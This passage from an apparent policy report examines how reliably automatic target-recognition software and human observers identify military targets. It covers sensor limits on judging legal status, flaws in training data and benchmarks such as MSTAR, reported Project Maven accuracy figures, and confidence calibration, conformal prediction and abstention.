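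The Army's tests show the same effect. Observers did better when the experimenters removed three vehicles from a set of 12, because two of the three looked like the T-72 and the other resembled a Russian self-propelled gun. Analysts therefore must measure the difficulty value *V* separately for each set of targets, or estimate it by comparing that set with others. *Guidance on methods and parameters for Army target acquisition models (2007)* describes experiments that produced new *V* values for several sets.

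All 12 vehicles in that set were tracked military vehicles, so an observer who saw a blurred shape already knew that it was military. The identification scores therefore don't measure how often people mistake a bulldozer for a tank. The scores are also averages over all the vehicles and observers, so the average could be good even if almost everyone got one type wrong.

### Trained observers and software

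The TTP figures come from experiments with an average of 15 observers each, all serving soldiers with experience of thermal imagers. Before the main test, each soldier had to identify at least 95% of the vehicles correctly in a preliminary test, and most identified all of them. A new recruit, or a tired officer looking at an unfamiliar type of vehicle, would probably do worse.

The figures do not apply directly to software, because the model includes the limits of the human eye and the brightness of the screen. Software reads the pixel values, so a dim display does not affect it, and it may find patterns too faint for a person to see. It may also fail on an image that a soldier would find easy, for example because the truck has an unusual load. The TTP curve cannot predict which of these effects will be larger. An army that specifies 13 pixels across the target for its recognition software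 is using a number based on human viewers, and testers would still have to measure how often the software is right at that resolution.

The figures do apply to the officer who checks the software's proposal by looking at the image. If the truck is 13 pixels wide, the officer has about an even chance of naming its type unaided, however confident the software is. Enlarging the image adds no detail.

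### Facts that no image contains

With enough resolution, an image shows what type of vehicle is present but not who is using it, so it cannot show whether an armed force has requisitioned a lorry. Similarly, when the same camera films two men in the same clothes, one can be a civilian and the other not.

Intent is also hard to determine from sensor data. A man digging beside a road could be burying a bomb or clearing a drain. A person lying still may be asleep, badly wounded or aiming a rifle, and a thermal camera would record a warm body in each case. Surrender is even harder to identify because armies disagree about what some of its signals mean.

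Sensors are also poor at showing who is inside a building or vehicle. A thermal camera measures the heat of a wall's outer surface, and ordinary window glass blocks most of the long-wave infrared from people behind it. A covered lorry's warm bonnet suggests that the engine has been running, but it doesn't show who is in the back. Someone who watched the passengers climb in an hour earlier would know more about who is inside than even the sharpest current image could show.

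Continuous observation can provide strong evidence about some of these facts. If a drone films a crew firing a mortar, there is little doubt that they are taking part in the fighting. But the footage shows what they did earlier, and if one of them is wounded a minute later, it may no longer be a sufficient reason to attack that person.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), a report on a meeting of specialists and officials, quotes an expert who discussed the 2004 battle of Fallujah, where US Marines had to tell fighters from civilians in a split second. The expert thought that people might never be able to predict how a machine would behave in those conditions, but pointed out that it could wait longer than a soldier before shooting. The machine has this advantage because it has no life to protect. Waiting improves the decision only if the person being watched then does something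 that the sensors can record and the software can interpret correctly.

### Target profiles and proxies

Sensors cannot measure legal status, so a target profile has to use measurable features as proxies for it. Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for public scrutiny of weapons, examined this in a 2019 discussion paper, *Target profiles*. The paper's simplest example is the landmine. A typical anti-personnel mine has a target profile of "anything heavier than 10 kg", which includes enemy soldiers but also children, animals and vehicles. An anti-vehicle mine might require 150 kg, which excludes most people on foot, but it still cannot distinguish a tank from a school bus.

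More sophisticated proxies fail in similar ways. Some anti-armour weapons identify targets by the shape of a heat source. In Article 36's example, a commander targets enemy armour with a weapon that responds to engine heat, in an area with civilian traffic. Civilian engines are also hot, so if the weapon can strike only once, every civilian vehicle in the area reduces the chance that it will hit a military one.

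Movement is just as ambiguous, because people may run towards a military post to attack it, to seek help or to escape something behind them. Software could analyse someone's movements over several days, but the legal scholar Maya Brehm, quoted by Article 36, warns that sorting people by such patterns "always entails a certain error rate".

Whether a person is carrying a weapon is an unreliable sign of whether they can lawfully be attacked. Police officers, guards and herders may carry rifles without taking any part in the war, and a soldier who wants to surrender may still have one slung over his shoulder. An unarmed officer directing an attack by radio can be a lawful target. Age and sex are even less reliable signs. Article 36 cites the suggestion, in US assessments of drone strikes, that men of military age could be presumed to be combatants, and warns that a weapon could apply the same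 presumption before a strike.

Designers can narrow a profile by requiring more features to match, but the weapon will then miss more real targets. They could also add exceptions, such as "attack a hot vehicle unless it has a red cross". Article 36 objects that this reverses the legal presumption, because people would have to prove to a machine that they were protected. The sensor might miss the emblem on a muddy ambulance, and fighters who learned that the emblem stopped attacks would have a reason to misuse it. An exception could still save lives as an extra safeguard, as long as nobody treated the absence of an emblem as evidence that a vehicle was military.

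### Equipment with distinctive signatures

These problems are much smaller for some military equipment. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) points out that missile interceptors and radar-seeking weapons like the Harpy have existed for decades. Article 36, which wants to ban systems that target people, accepts that a profile based on the recorded sounds of individual enemy ships might match very little else.

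Trophy protects tanks and other armoured vehicles from rockets and missiles. Its radar detects an incoming projectile, its computer calculates the path, and it fires only if the projectile is going to hit the vehicle. Sensors can provide the data for this decision because it depends on the projectile's path, which the radar can measure directly, and not on who launched it or why.

Objects in the air are not always easy to classify. According to a speaker at the ICRC meeting, Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets, was almost 90% effective at intercepting its targets but had sometimes mistaken friendly aircraft for threats. The 90% figure measures how often it hit what it aimed at, not how often it aimed at the wrong thing. The C-RAM system defends bases against rockets and mortar shells. In addition to using its own sensors, it is kept supplied by its operators with the flight paths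 of civilian and friendly aircraft, which its computer uses to work out where it may fire. Another speaker said that nobody had reported any civilian harm from C-RAM in 11 years, but did not say how often it had fired.

A distinctive signature also identifies only the target. Lundgren and Wood note that debris from an intercepted missile can kill people on the ground, and the radar that tracked the missile precisely may have recorded nothing about them. A signature can stay the same when the target's legal status changes, as when a warship's crew surrenders but its engines go on making the same sound.

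People are much harder to assess, because their legal protection from attack can change from one minute to the next while their shape, heat and clothing stay the same. *Current target acquisition methodology in force on force simulations* (Hixson, Miller and Mazz, 2017) reports that the Army has developed criteria for how well observers can distinguish people as well as vehicles. These criteria can help predict whether an observer will make out a person, or perhaps what the person is holding, but they cannot show whether that person has stopped fighting.

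Article 36 thinks that existing law might allow a system to target people only where its users had kept civilians out of the area for as long as it was operating. Even then, the system would need some way to recognise soldiers who were wounded or trying to surrender. The organisation also objects on moral grounds that such a system reduces people to data points before killing them. Better sensors would not remove that objection, but the practical case against these systems does not depend on it. Even if an army cleared every civilian from a valley and its weapon correctly recognised every enemy soldier, the weapon might still kill a man who had put down his rifle.

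## How recognition software labels a target and what data it learns from

A landmine's target profile is a weight that its designer chose, so anyone who knows the figure can object to it. Most current recognition software has no such figure. Developers collect thousands of images, label the objects in them, and run a training program that adjusts millions of numbers inside the software until its answers match the labels. Together, these numbers are the target profile, but engineers can't directly read from them what the software will treat as a target. The developers may believe the software recognises military trucks by their cargo beds when it is responding to the gravel around them. To find out, they have to test it on images that show one without the other.

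### From image to label

Suppose a drone photographs a road with a military truck, some civilian lorries and a bus. The software first looks for candidate regions, parts of the image that might contain an object. Older programs picked out patches that were brighter or hotter than their surroundings. Current ones usually use a neural network, a program built from many layers of simple calculations, to draw a rectangle around each possible object. The software misses the truck if the network doesn't draw a rectangle around it.

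The software then reduces the pixels in each region to a list of numbers, called features, that describe what is there. Engineers used to design these features by hand, for example a vehicle's length or the pattern of its strongest radar reflections. A neural network learns its features during training. Its early layers typically respond to edges, and later ones to larger arrangements such as a row of wheels.

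From the features, the software calculates a score *s* for every class in its training data. Most networks convert the scores into shares that add up to 1:

*p*(class) = e^*s*(class) / (sum of e^*s* over all classes)

If the software scores an image 3 for a military truck, 2 for a civilian lorry and 0 for a bus, the softmax function converts those scores into shares of 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. Developers often call the largest share the software's confidence, although it need not match how often the label is right. The shares cover only the classes that the developers included, so an image of a combine harvester would still have its shares divided among truck, lorry and bus.

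Finally, the software reports a military truck only if the share reaches a set threshold. It would report this one with a threshold of 0.7 but not with 0.8. In video, a share that hovers around the threshold can make the report appear and disappear. Something similar happened in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme started in 2017 to find objects in drone footage. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Katrina Manson, a reporter who wrote a book about Maven, says that its first algorithms assessed each frame separately, so their markings flickered on and off. The analysts found this distracting and soon stopped using the algorithms.

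### Moving the threshold

The threshold determines how many of the software's mistakes are missed targets and how many are false alarms. The middle row of the table repeats the earlier example of 20 military trucks among 1,000 vehicles, and the other rows add invented results for a lower and a higher threshold.

| Threshold | Military trucks reported | Military trucks missed | Other vehicles reported | Precision |
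|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 0 | 98 | 17% |
| Middle | 19 | 1 | about 20 | 49% |
| High | 16 | 4 | 5 | 76% |

Raising the threshold from the middle to the high setting removes about 15 false reports but misses three more real trucks. An analyst searching old footage might prefer the low setting, because a false report only requires a second look. Someone choosing a setting for a weapon has much stronger reasons to accept missed trucks in exchange for fewer false reports.

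Changing the threshold does not make the software better at telling trucks from other vehicles. Reducing missed trucks and false alarms together takes better images, features or training data. Engineers compare systems by plotting detection probability against false-alarm rate at every threshold, which gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A buyer needs both rates from the same point on that curve. A brochure that combined the low setting's detection probability (100%) with the high setting's false-alarm rate (0.5%) would be misleading, because the system cannot achieve both at one setting.

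### A confusion matrix

Unlike a single false-alarm rate, a confusion matrix shows which objects cause the false alarms. It lists what each object was and how the software labelled it. The following example is an invented test with 100 vehicles of each kind.

| What it really was | Labelled military truck | Labelled civilian lorry | Labelled bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military truck | 90 | 9 | 1 |
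| Civilian lorry | 12 | 86 | 2 |
| Bus | 1 | 3 | 96 |

The software labelled 272 of the 300 vehicles correctly (91%). It labelled 13 of the 200 civilian vehicles as military trucks, and 12 of those 13 were lorries.

The kind of civilian traffic therefore matters as much as the amount. In a district with 20 military trucks, 80 lorries and 900 buses, about 49% of the software's military truck reports would be right. With 900 lorries and 80 buses instead, only about 14% would be right. The base rate is 2% in both cases. A manufacturer that tested this software only against buses could truthfully report a false-alarm rate of 1%, but that figure would badly mislead an officer using the software near a haulage depot.

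### What the data must contain

Training images have to show each target in the forms an army will meet. For a tank, that means every version in service, with its turret turned and its hatches open, in different seasons, from all sides and from the heights at which the drones will fly. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Manson says that Maven's software was not adapted to Ukraine, to snow or to tanks when Russia invaded in February 2022. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of her book, adds that the software struggled with Russian tanks whose turrets had blown off. Labelled images of wrecks would help the software avoid proposing strikes on them.

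Concealment is hard to reproduce. Researchers often imitate it by blanking out part of an image. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) built a large collection of radar images of vehicles, *ATRNet-STAR*, and found that real cover looks different. A tree beside a truck can hide part of it and also add echoes of its own. The collection leaves out some of the worst cases because the labellers could not label vehicles that were too heavily hidden. Most of the flights were also at night in light wind, with no rain or snow.

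The data must also include the civilian objects that are easiest to mistake for targets, and these are not always vehicles. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes an October 2020 sales demonstration of a targeting algorithm that could supposedly distinguish military from civilian vehicles. In the demonstration video, the algorithm marked a tree and a man walking through a car park as identical targets.

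Public radar data are poor for this purpose. MSTAR, an American collection from the 1990s, contains military vehicles, while ATRNet-STAR contains only civilian ones. Liu and colleagues combined the two in a test with 50 types of vehicle, and the best network identified the type correctly 85.2% of the time. But the military images came from an American radar with a resolution of 30 cm, mostly over one grassy site, and the civilian ones came from Chinese drones with a resolution of 12 to 15 cm. A network could use these differences between the images, rather than the vehicles themselves, to separate military from civilian.

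The labels must also be correct. Liu and colleagues could be fairly sure of theirs because they hired the vehicles, recorded where they put them and took ordinary photographs for comparison. Nobody has such records for an enemy's vehicles. If analysts label blurred images by eye, the software will learn their mistakes, and a test that uses the same analysts' labels will count those mistakes as correct.

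### How near-duplicates inflate scores

Developers need to keep some images out of training so they can test the software on them later. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) notes that developers commonly divide the collection at random. This works well when the images are independent, but military images rarely are. A ten-second video of one truck, at 25 frames a second, gives 250 almost identical pictures. If a random split puts 175 of them in training and 75 in the test, the software can score well on the 75 by matching them to pictures it has already processed.

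Suppose software is right 95% of the time on test images that have a near-copy in the training data, and 60% of the time on new ones. If four-fifths of the test images have a near-copy, it will score 88% overall. An army that bought it for a new region would see accuracy closer to 60%. Developers can correct the inflated score by keeping all images of the same vehicle, place and day together in either the training set or the test set, and by taking test images only from places that do not appear in training.

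The main test in ATRNet-STAR randomly assigns 70% of the images to training and 30% to testing. The radar records each vehicle in four polarisations, which are combinations of the directions in which the transmitted and received waves vibrate, so images from the same pass over the same vehicle can end up in both sets. A network trained on only one polarisation correctly identified 84.6% of the vehicles in the other three, which suggests that the four versions are very similar. Nobody appears to have measured how much this overlap raises the main score.

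### MSTAR and its 99%

For more than 25 years, researchers have used MSTAR as the standard test for recognising vehicles in radar images. In the usual version, the software learns ten types of military vehicle from 3,671 images taken at a downward angle of 17 degrees, then identifies the vehicles in 3,203 images taken at 15 degrees. Neural networks now identify about 99% of them correctly.

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a modern network on the MSTAR images and reached 99.1% accuracy. He then blacked out the middle of every image, removing the vehicle and leaving only a 16-pixel-wide border of ground, and trained the network again. It still named the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. This is possible because, according to *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023),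 the MSTAR team often photographed all the examples of one type against the same background, so the software can learn to recognise a type such as the T-72 from the ground around it.

When Shaya blacked out the surroundings instead, his network was right 98.5% of the time, so networks can recognise the vehicles too. His experiment shows only that a score of 99% is no evidence of which cue a network uses. An army would need to know which one, because enemy tanks will not be on the ground where the training images were taken.

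Researchers had found this problem by 2004 but kept using MSTAR, largely because they had little other data. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, a 2020 survey, lists the problem among MSTAR's main flaws and adds that researchers have created so many versions of the test that their results are hard to compare.

### Familiar and changed conditions

The ATRNet-STAR dataset was meant to replace MSTAR. Liu and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, collected images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene, at four downward angles and from all sides. They tested ten recognition networks, first with the images split randomly between training and testing, and then with one condition at a time changed between the two. With 40 vehicle types, random guessing would be right 2.5% of the time.

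| What changed between training and test | Best accuracy | Best network |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 96.4% | SARATR-X |
| Radar frequency | 89.2% | SARATR-X |
| Polarisation | 84.6% | SARATR-X |
| Downward angle, from 15° to between 30° and 60° | 43.1% | ConvNeXt |
| Scene, from open ground to city, factory and woodland | 33.6% | HDANet |
| Side of the vehicle, from a 60° slice to the rest | 29.0% | ViT |

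The table overstates how well the technology would perform in use, because an army has to choose one network before it knows which condition will change. HDANet, the best in new scenes, scored only 16.4% on unfamiliar sides of the vehicle. ViT was best on unfamiliar sides but scored only 76.4% under familiar conditions.

These networks also had an easier task than they would in a weapon, because each image contained one vehicle and the software only had to name it. In a separate test, the software had to find the vehicle, draw a rectangle that overlapped it well enough, and name it. The best score on a standard measure of all three fell from 95.5% in familiar conditions to 37.2% in new scenes. Liu and colleagues had kept the vehicles well apart, so neither test included closely packed vehicles like those in a crowded car park.

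In other ways the tests are harsher than real use. The networks were trained on one side of a vehicle and tested on the others, which no sensible developer would do in practice. They also had to name the exact model, so mistaking one small car for another counted as a full error, though it would not matter to a soldier who needs to tell a truck from a car. The results are good evidence that a high score under familiar conditions is a poor predictor of performance elsewhere, but they do not predict how often a military system would choose the wrong target.

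### Why the scores fall

Shaya repeated his blackout experiment on ATRNet-STAR to see how much of the drop in accuracy in new scenes came from the background. His network scored 96.8% on held-out images from the scenes it had trained on and 22.8% in new scenes. With the surroundings blacked out, the score in new scenes rose to 30.8%, so reliance on backgrounds from training had been causing some of the errors.

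But most of the drop remained. Even the network that received only the vehicle fell from 94.7% to 30.8%. The ground may still explain part of this, because Shaya's square around each vehicle was 80 pixels wide and the typical vehicle was only 45. But buildings and trees also change a vehicle's own echoes, so methods that only teach software to ignore the background are unlikely to be enough.

Training on more radar images did not solve the problem either. SARATR-X, a general-purpose network first trained on about 180,000 radar images, relied on the background more than a network first trained on ordinary photographs. On MSTAR images with the vehicle removed, SARATR-X scored 79.2%, compared with 73.3% for the other network. Both scored 99.1% on the complete images, so the usual test would not have revealed the difference.

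Shaya also measured how accuracy fell as the gap between training and test viewing angles grew. He trained each network on 230 images of every vehicle and varied only the downward angles at which the radar had taken them. The average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help, because it left fewer images at the angle nearest to the test. The result might be different with far more images at every angle, but he did not test this.

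A more realistic experiment left gaps for only some of the vehicles. Shaya trained networks on images of 30 types at both 15 and 60 degrees, and of another ten only at 15 degrees. At 60 degrees, the networks correctly identified 68.6% of the images of the 30 types but only 9.0% of the images of the ten, and they labelled 89.5% of the images of the ten as one of the 30. When none of the types had training images at 60 degrees, the networks had identified 22.4% of the images of the same ten correctly, so adding 60-degree images of the other types reduced accuracy on these ten.

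This failure is dangerous in a targeting system because an army will usually have plenty of images of common vehicles and few of rare ones, and testers who see good results for the common vehicles may conclude that the software works at that angle. As a simple safeguard, Shaya suggests that the system, which has the angle of each image, compare it with the training data for each candidate vehicle and send the image to an analyst if the gap is large. His work is a single-author preprint that uses two main networks, but its scores in new scenes are within the range that Liu and colleagues reported.

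### Project Maven's figures

Much less has been published on how well fielded software performs. Maven's first combat trial began in December 2017, using video from small ScanEagle drones in the Middle East. According to UAS Vision, the software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60% of the time in the first few days, and about 80% after just over a week and several updates.

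Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, another review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong during early use in Somalia. Both accounts can be true, because they may describe different rates. If software correctly labels eight out of ten vehicles but also marks 12 shadows as vehicles, it has found 80% of the vehicles, and 60% of its reports are wrong. Software with this many false reports can still be useful. During one live raid in Somalia, Maven marked a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had noticed.

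In the most widely quoted comparison, from press reports in 2024, human analysts with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified objects correctly about 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, with lower scores in snow. The Kyiv Independent, citing Bloomberg, described the technology as improving but with a long way to go. These figures are old, and they lack the false-alarm rate and mix of test objects needed to work out how many target reports would be wrong.

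No newer accuracy figure appears to be public. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026) distinguishes Maven's recognition software from the Maven Smart System, the platform that displays the software's results, and explains that analysts check the software's labels. It claims that the platform can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but gives no error rates.

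The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's imagery work in 2023, claims in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that the software can tell objects from non-objects "with high accuracy". Its director has mainly reported gains in speed. He told The Cipher Brief that the delay in producing detections had improved by 80% in a year, but that figure doesn't show whether the detections are right. The agency has at least begun an accreditation scheme with common criteria for accuracy and reliability, according to MeriTalk. Even rough results from the scheme, if published, would reveal more about accuracy and reliability than the figures given to the press.

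Software that runs on the weapon itself seems to be further behind. Manson says in her interview with Bateman that automatic target recognition "has not been successful" on the autonomous drones the US has been developing. The Pentagon adapted Maven's algorithms for them and supplied a large amount of data on Chinese ships, and the software could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. She attributes the disappointing results partly to late deliveries and the difficulty of fitting the software to many kinds of drone, so better data alone would not have been enough.

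### Why suitable data are scarce

*Point, click, destroy* estimates that training a single algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images. Collecting that many is feasible for a common truck, but an enemy may own only a few launchers of a new type and keep them under cover. More images also bring diminishing returns. In one of their tests, Liu and colleagues found that accuracy fell by about the same amount each time they cut the training data by the same proportion. If that pattern held, going from 1,000 images to 10,000 would improve accuracy only about as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

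Labelling is slow even in peacetime. Eight people spent six months collecting the images for ATRNet-STAR, then 14 labellers and two inspectors spent about four months on the labels. The collectors could hire their vehicles and choose where to park them. In a war, the people who could label an image reliably are usually busy, and confirming the label may require someone to visit a place the enemy holds.

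Developers can produce artificial images instead by simulating how a radar or camera would record a three-dimensional model of the vehicle. They can choose any angle, and every label is correct. But the simulation leaves things out. Liu and colleagues say that simulated radar images differ from real ones in their background, their graininess and the way the vehicle reflects radar waves. A network may learn the peculiarities of the simulation, just as it learned the ground in MSTAR.

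SAMPLE, a public collection that pairs real radar images with simulated ones, makes the problem look easier than it is. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) points out that SAMPLE's simulations use computer models of the actual vehicles that the MSTAR team photographed. An army will seldom have a model of an enemy vehicle that is exact down to the dents, tools and spare fuel cans. Simulated images can still reasonably fill gaps in training data, but they are a poor substitute for real images in the final test.

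Secrecy makes this harder to judge. Kraus notes that Maven has been exempt from freedom of information requests for years and that its budget is classified. Armed forces have good reason not to publish which vehicles the software misses, since an enemy would use more of them. They may also have much better images than any university, in which case the results from ATRNet-STAR would understate how well military software performs. But outsiders cannot check this, and over half of the published studies on recognising targets in radar images still use MSTAR.

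### Can wartime footage close the gap?

Developers reply that war now produces the missing data. Drones film real enemy vehicles every day, in mud and snow, damaged or under camouflage nets, and an archive such as Ukraine's can supply scenes that testers would not think to stage. Developers can also retrain software much faster than before. Striveworks (2026), a US company, says that in a Navy demonstration its platform took in new data continuously and delivered retrained models within hours, and that this kept the models accurate as conditions at sea changed.

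Maven's experience in 2022 gives this argument some support. Manson told Bateman that the Americans gathered more satellite images, asked Microsoft and Amazon for better algorithms and retrained the software overnight on pictures of the long line of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. The software then began to find targets. According to *Point, click, destroy*, the project also narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine.

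But a column of tanks on a main road is unusually easy to identify, and Manson told Hendrix that Maven "still wasn't good enough" in Ukraine. Striveworks sells the product it describes, and its announcement gives no error rates. Neither source includes the figure an officer would most need, which is how often retrained software mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one.

Combat footage is also a biased sample. Drone crews film what they are hunting, so an archive may contain thousands of clips of tanks and very few of ordinary lorries. The label often records only what the crew believed at the time, and the explosion may destroy the evidence that would have corrected it. If developers treat an officer's approval of a strike as proof that the label was right, each mistaken approval adds a wrong label to the training data, which can lead to further mistakes. A million frames may also come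 from only a few thousand vehicles. If developers split those frames at random, the same vehicles will appear in both the training and test data, and the resulting high score will be almost meaningless as a measure of how well the software recognises new vehicles.

Some of these problems have practical solutions. Crews could deliberately film ordinary traffic, and developers could label only the vehicles that someone had identified from a second source. They could train the software on footage up to the end of March, for example, and test it on April footage from another part of the front that included civilian vehicles. If both error rates were low, that would be strong evidence that the archive had helped.

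The result would still be valid only for a while. Colijn and Podar, who argue for strict regulation of these systems, give the example of an army that changes its uniforms during a war, so that the training images no longer match the soldiers. Frequent retraining is the obvious response, but each retraining produces a new version of the software, whose error rates testers have not yet measured.

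## Confidence scores, unfamiliar objects and decoys

Recognition software usually attaches a confidence score to each label, such as 0.95 for a military truck. The software calculates this score from the image alone, so an officer can read it as a 95% chance that the label is right only if testers have compared many scores with what the objects really were. Without that comparison, the officer could easily mistake the score for a probability and misjudge how far to trust the report.

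### Why 0.95 need not mean 95%

In the earlier example, the software gave an image raw scores of 3, 2 and 0, and the softmax function turned them into a confidence of 0.705 for a military truck. If the raw scores were twice as large (6, 4 and 0), the software would choose the same label with a confidence of 0.879. Training tends to inflate the raw scores because it keeps increasing the correct label's share even after the software labels every training image correctly. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) describes a vehicle-detection network whose scores were too close to 0 and 1, so the researchers had to move them towards the middle.

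Software is calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the labels it scores at 0.8 are correct. Testers cannot check this on a single label, which is either right or wrong, so they group labels with similar scores. The following invented test uses 1,000 vehicles that the testers have identified independently.

| Confidence | Labels | Average confidence | Correct labels | Share correct | Gap |
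|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 200 | 60% | 110 | 55% | 5 points |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 300 | 80% | 210 | 70% | 10 points |
| Above 0.9 | 500 | 95% | 400 | 80% | 15 points |

An officer who relied only on labels with confidence scores above 0.9 would expect about one in 20 to be wrong, but the real figure is one in five.

The usual summary of these gaps is the expected calibration error (ECE), an average that gives larger groups more weight:

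ECE = sum over all groups of (labels in the group / all labels) × |share correct − average confidence|.

Here the weighted average is 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 15 = 11.5 percentage points, or 0.115. Because an average can hide a large error in one group, *Galaxy Morphology Classification* (2026), an astronomy paper, also defines a maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any group. In this test it is 15 points and occurs in the group an officer would trust most.

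A low ECE does not make software useful. If 20 of 1,000 vehicles are military trucks, a program that gave every vehicle a 2% chance of being one would be perfectly calibrated, but it could not tell the trucks from the other vehicles.

Calibration also depends on the mix of vehicles. Suppose that half the vehicles in a test are military trucks, and that 95% of the vehicles given a score of 0.95 are military trucks. A military truck is then 19 times as likely as another vehicle to get that score. In a district with 49 other vehicles for every military truck, the odds that a vehicle with this score is a military truck are 19 to 49, a probability of about 28%, even though the software and the images are no worse. Developers could correct the scores only if they knew what share of the district's vehicles were military trucks.

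### Recalibration

Developers can correct overconfident scores after training. In the most common method, temperature scaling, they divide all the raw scores by one number, called the temperature, before calculating the shares. Dividing 6, 4 and 0 by 2 brings the confidence back from 0.879 to 0.705 without changing the label. Developers choose the temperature that best fits a set of labelled images they kept out of training, so they are assuming that the images in use will resemble that set.

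In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested temperature scaling on images unlike those used to set the temperature. They set the temperature for each of 16 networks on clear satellite and aerial images, then added simulated cloud. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clear images to 34% at the third of five levels of cloud and 15% at the fifth, where cloud covered the whole image. Some loss of accuracy was inevitable, since cloud hides the ground, but the more serious problem was that the networks' confidence fell much less. Among networks first trained on satellite or aerial images, the average expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.400 at the third level before temperature scaling and 0.403 after it, compared with about 0.03 on clear images.

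Networks first trained on ordinary photographs had a lower ECE under cloud, but temperature scaling did not help them either. The networks' calibration ranking on clear images was almost unrelated to their ranking under cloud, so choosing the best-calibrated network in advance would not have solved the problem. Replacing the last stage of the network with a different statistical model roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images.

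These networks labelled whole scenes rather than vehicles, and Lehmann and colleagues retrained only the last stage of each one, so a military system might do better. But *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026), which combined camera and radar images, also reports overconfidence in cloudy areas, although one network stayed close to calibrated.

Temperature scaling, which adjusts every confidence score using a single number, may also be too crude a correction. In *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a program that finds people in thermal images. Giving it the measured temperature difference between each person and the surroundings improved detection slightly compared with a greyscale imitation of the readings. But the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.142, compared with about 0.05 when the researchers paired the readings with the wrong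 people, and temperature scaling did not close that gap.

Some newer methods adjust the confidence according to how much training data resembles the object. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) tested this on software for self-driving cars. When the researchers degraded the sensor data, ordinary recalibration helped little, while the adjusted version did consistently better. It also improved the calibration of the labels when they set it up on streets in Boston and tested it in Singapore, so the benefit extended beyond artificially degraded data. Moving between two peaceful cities is a much milder change than moving to a battlefield.

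Even successful recalibration corrects only the confidence score. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a test in fog in which recalibration improved the scores but the software still located objects less accurately. An officer would then have a better estimate of the risk, but the software would be no better at finding targets.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible labels instead of a single one. *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2007) explains that the user chooses an acceptable error rate, such as 5%, and the method produces sets that contain the correct label 95% of the time.

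In a simple version, testers take 99 images whose correct labels they know and record the share the software gave to the correct label in each. They rank these shares from highest to lowest and take the 95th as the cut-off. For a new image, they keep every label whose share reaches the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.2, the image with shares of 0.705 for a military truck, 0.259 for a civilian lorry and 0.035 for a bus gets the set "military truck or civilian lorry". The set shows an officer that the software has not ruled out a lorry.

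The 95% figure holds because the share given to the new image's correct label is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100. This requires the new image and the 99 test images to come from the same conditions. If the software gives correct labels lower shares in snow than in the test images, more of them will fall below the cut-off and the sets will miss the correct label more than 5% of the time. The 99 images must also be separate examples, not 99 frames of one truck.

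An army could recalculate the cut-off for snow, but it would need new images with known labels. *Self-supervised conformal prediction for uncertainty quantification in Poisson imaging problems* (2025) identifies the shortage of such data as a major practical obstacle. Shafer and Vovk describe the method for a setting in which the user learns each correct label before making the next prediction, but in war nobody may ever find out what a distant vehicle was.

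Even under familiar conditions, 95% is an average over all objects. If ten of 1,000 vehicles are ambulances, the sets could omit the correct label for every ambulance and still reach 95%. The error rate can also be much higher than 5% among sets containing only "military truck". An overall error rate of 5% allows about 50 wrong sets among 1,000 vehicles. If 20 of those sets label civilian vehicles only as military trucks, and 19 real military trucks get the same label, about half of these apparently certain reports are wrong.

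### Abstention

Software can also abstain, withholding its label and passing the image to an analyst when its confidence is low. This can work even if the scores are not fully calibrated. In the invented test above, the scores over 0.9 were too high, but 80% of the labels with those scores were correct, compared with 72% of all 1,000 labels. Withholding the other labels would therefore have removed a larger proportion of the wrong labels than of the right ones.

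Abstention relies on mistakes having lower confidence scores than correct answers, which stopped being true under heavy cloud. Lehmann and colleagues had each network withhold the 10% of its labels with the lowest confidence scores. As the images got worse, the gain in accuracy from withholding these labels fell to about zero, and for a few networks withholding them slightly reduced accuracy. Across all the simulated cloud, noise and blur, about one image in ten had substantially changed network features and a wrong label with a confidence above 0.9, so a cut-off of 0.9 would have accepted all of these wrong labels.

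This weakens Sari's proposal that a weapon could apply the legal rule on doubt by holding fire when its confidence is below a set level. The cut-off would work in the conditions where testers set it, but could fail where doubt is most justified.

An operator also gets no low score as a warning when the software misses an object entirely. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* describes a detector whose developers tuned its cut-offs on familiar road scenes. On a different collection of scenes, most of its errors were missed objects. If a targeting system missed an ambulance parked beside a truck, it would produce no score for the ambulance and might report the truck with well-founded confidence.

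### Objects unlike the training data

Recognition software always assigns an object one of the labels it learned, so developers can add a separate measure of unfamiliarity, such as the distance between the object's features and those of the nearest training images. If the distance is large, the system marks the object as unknown.

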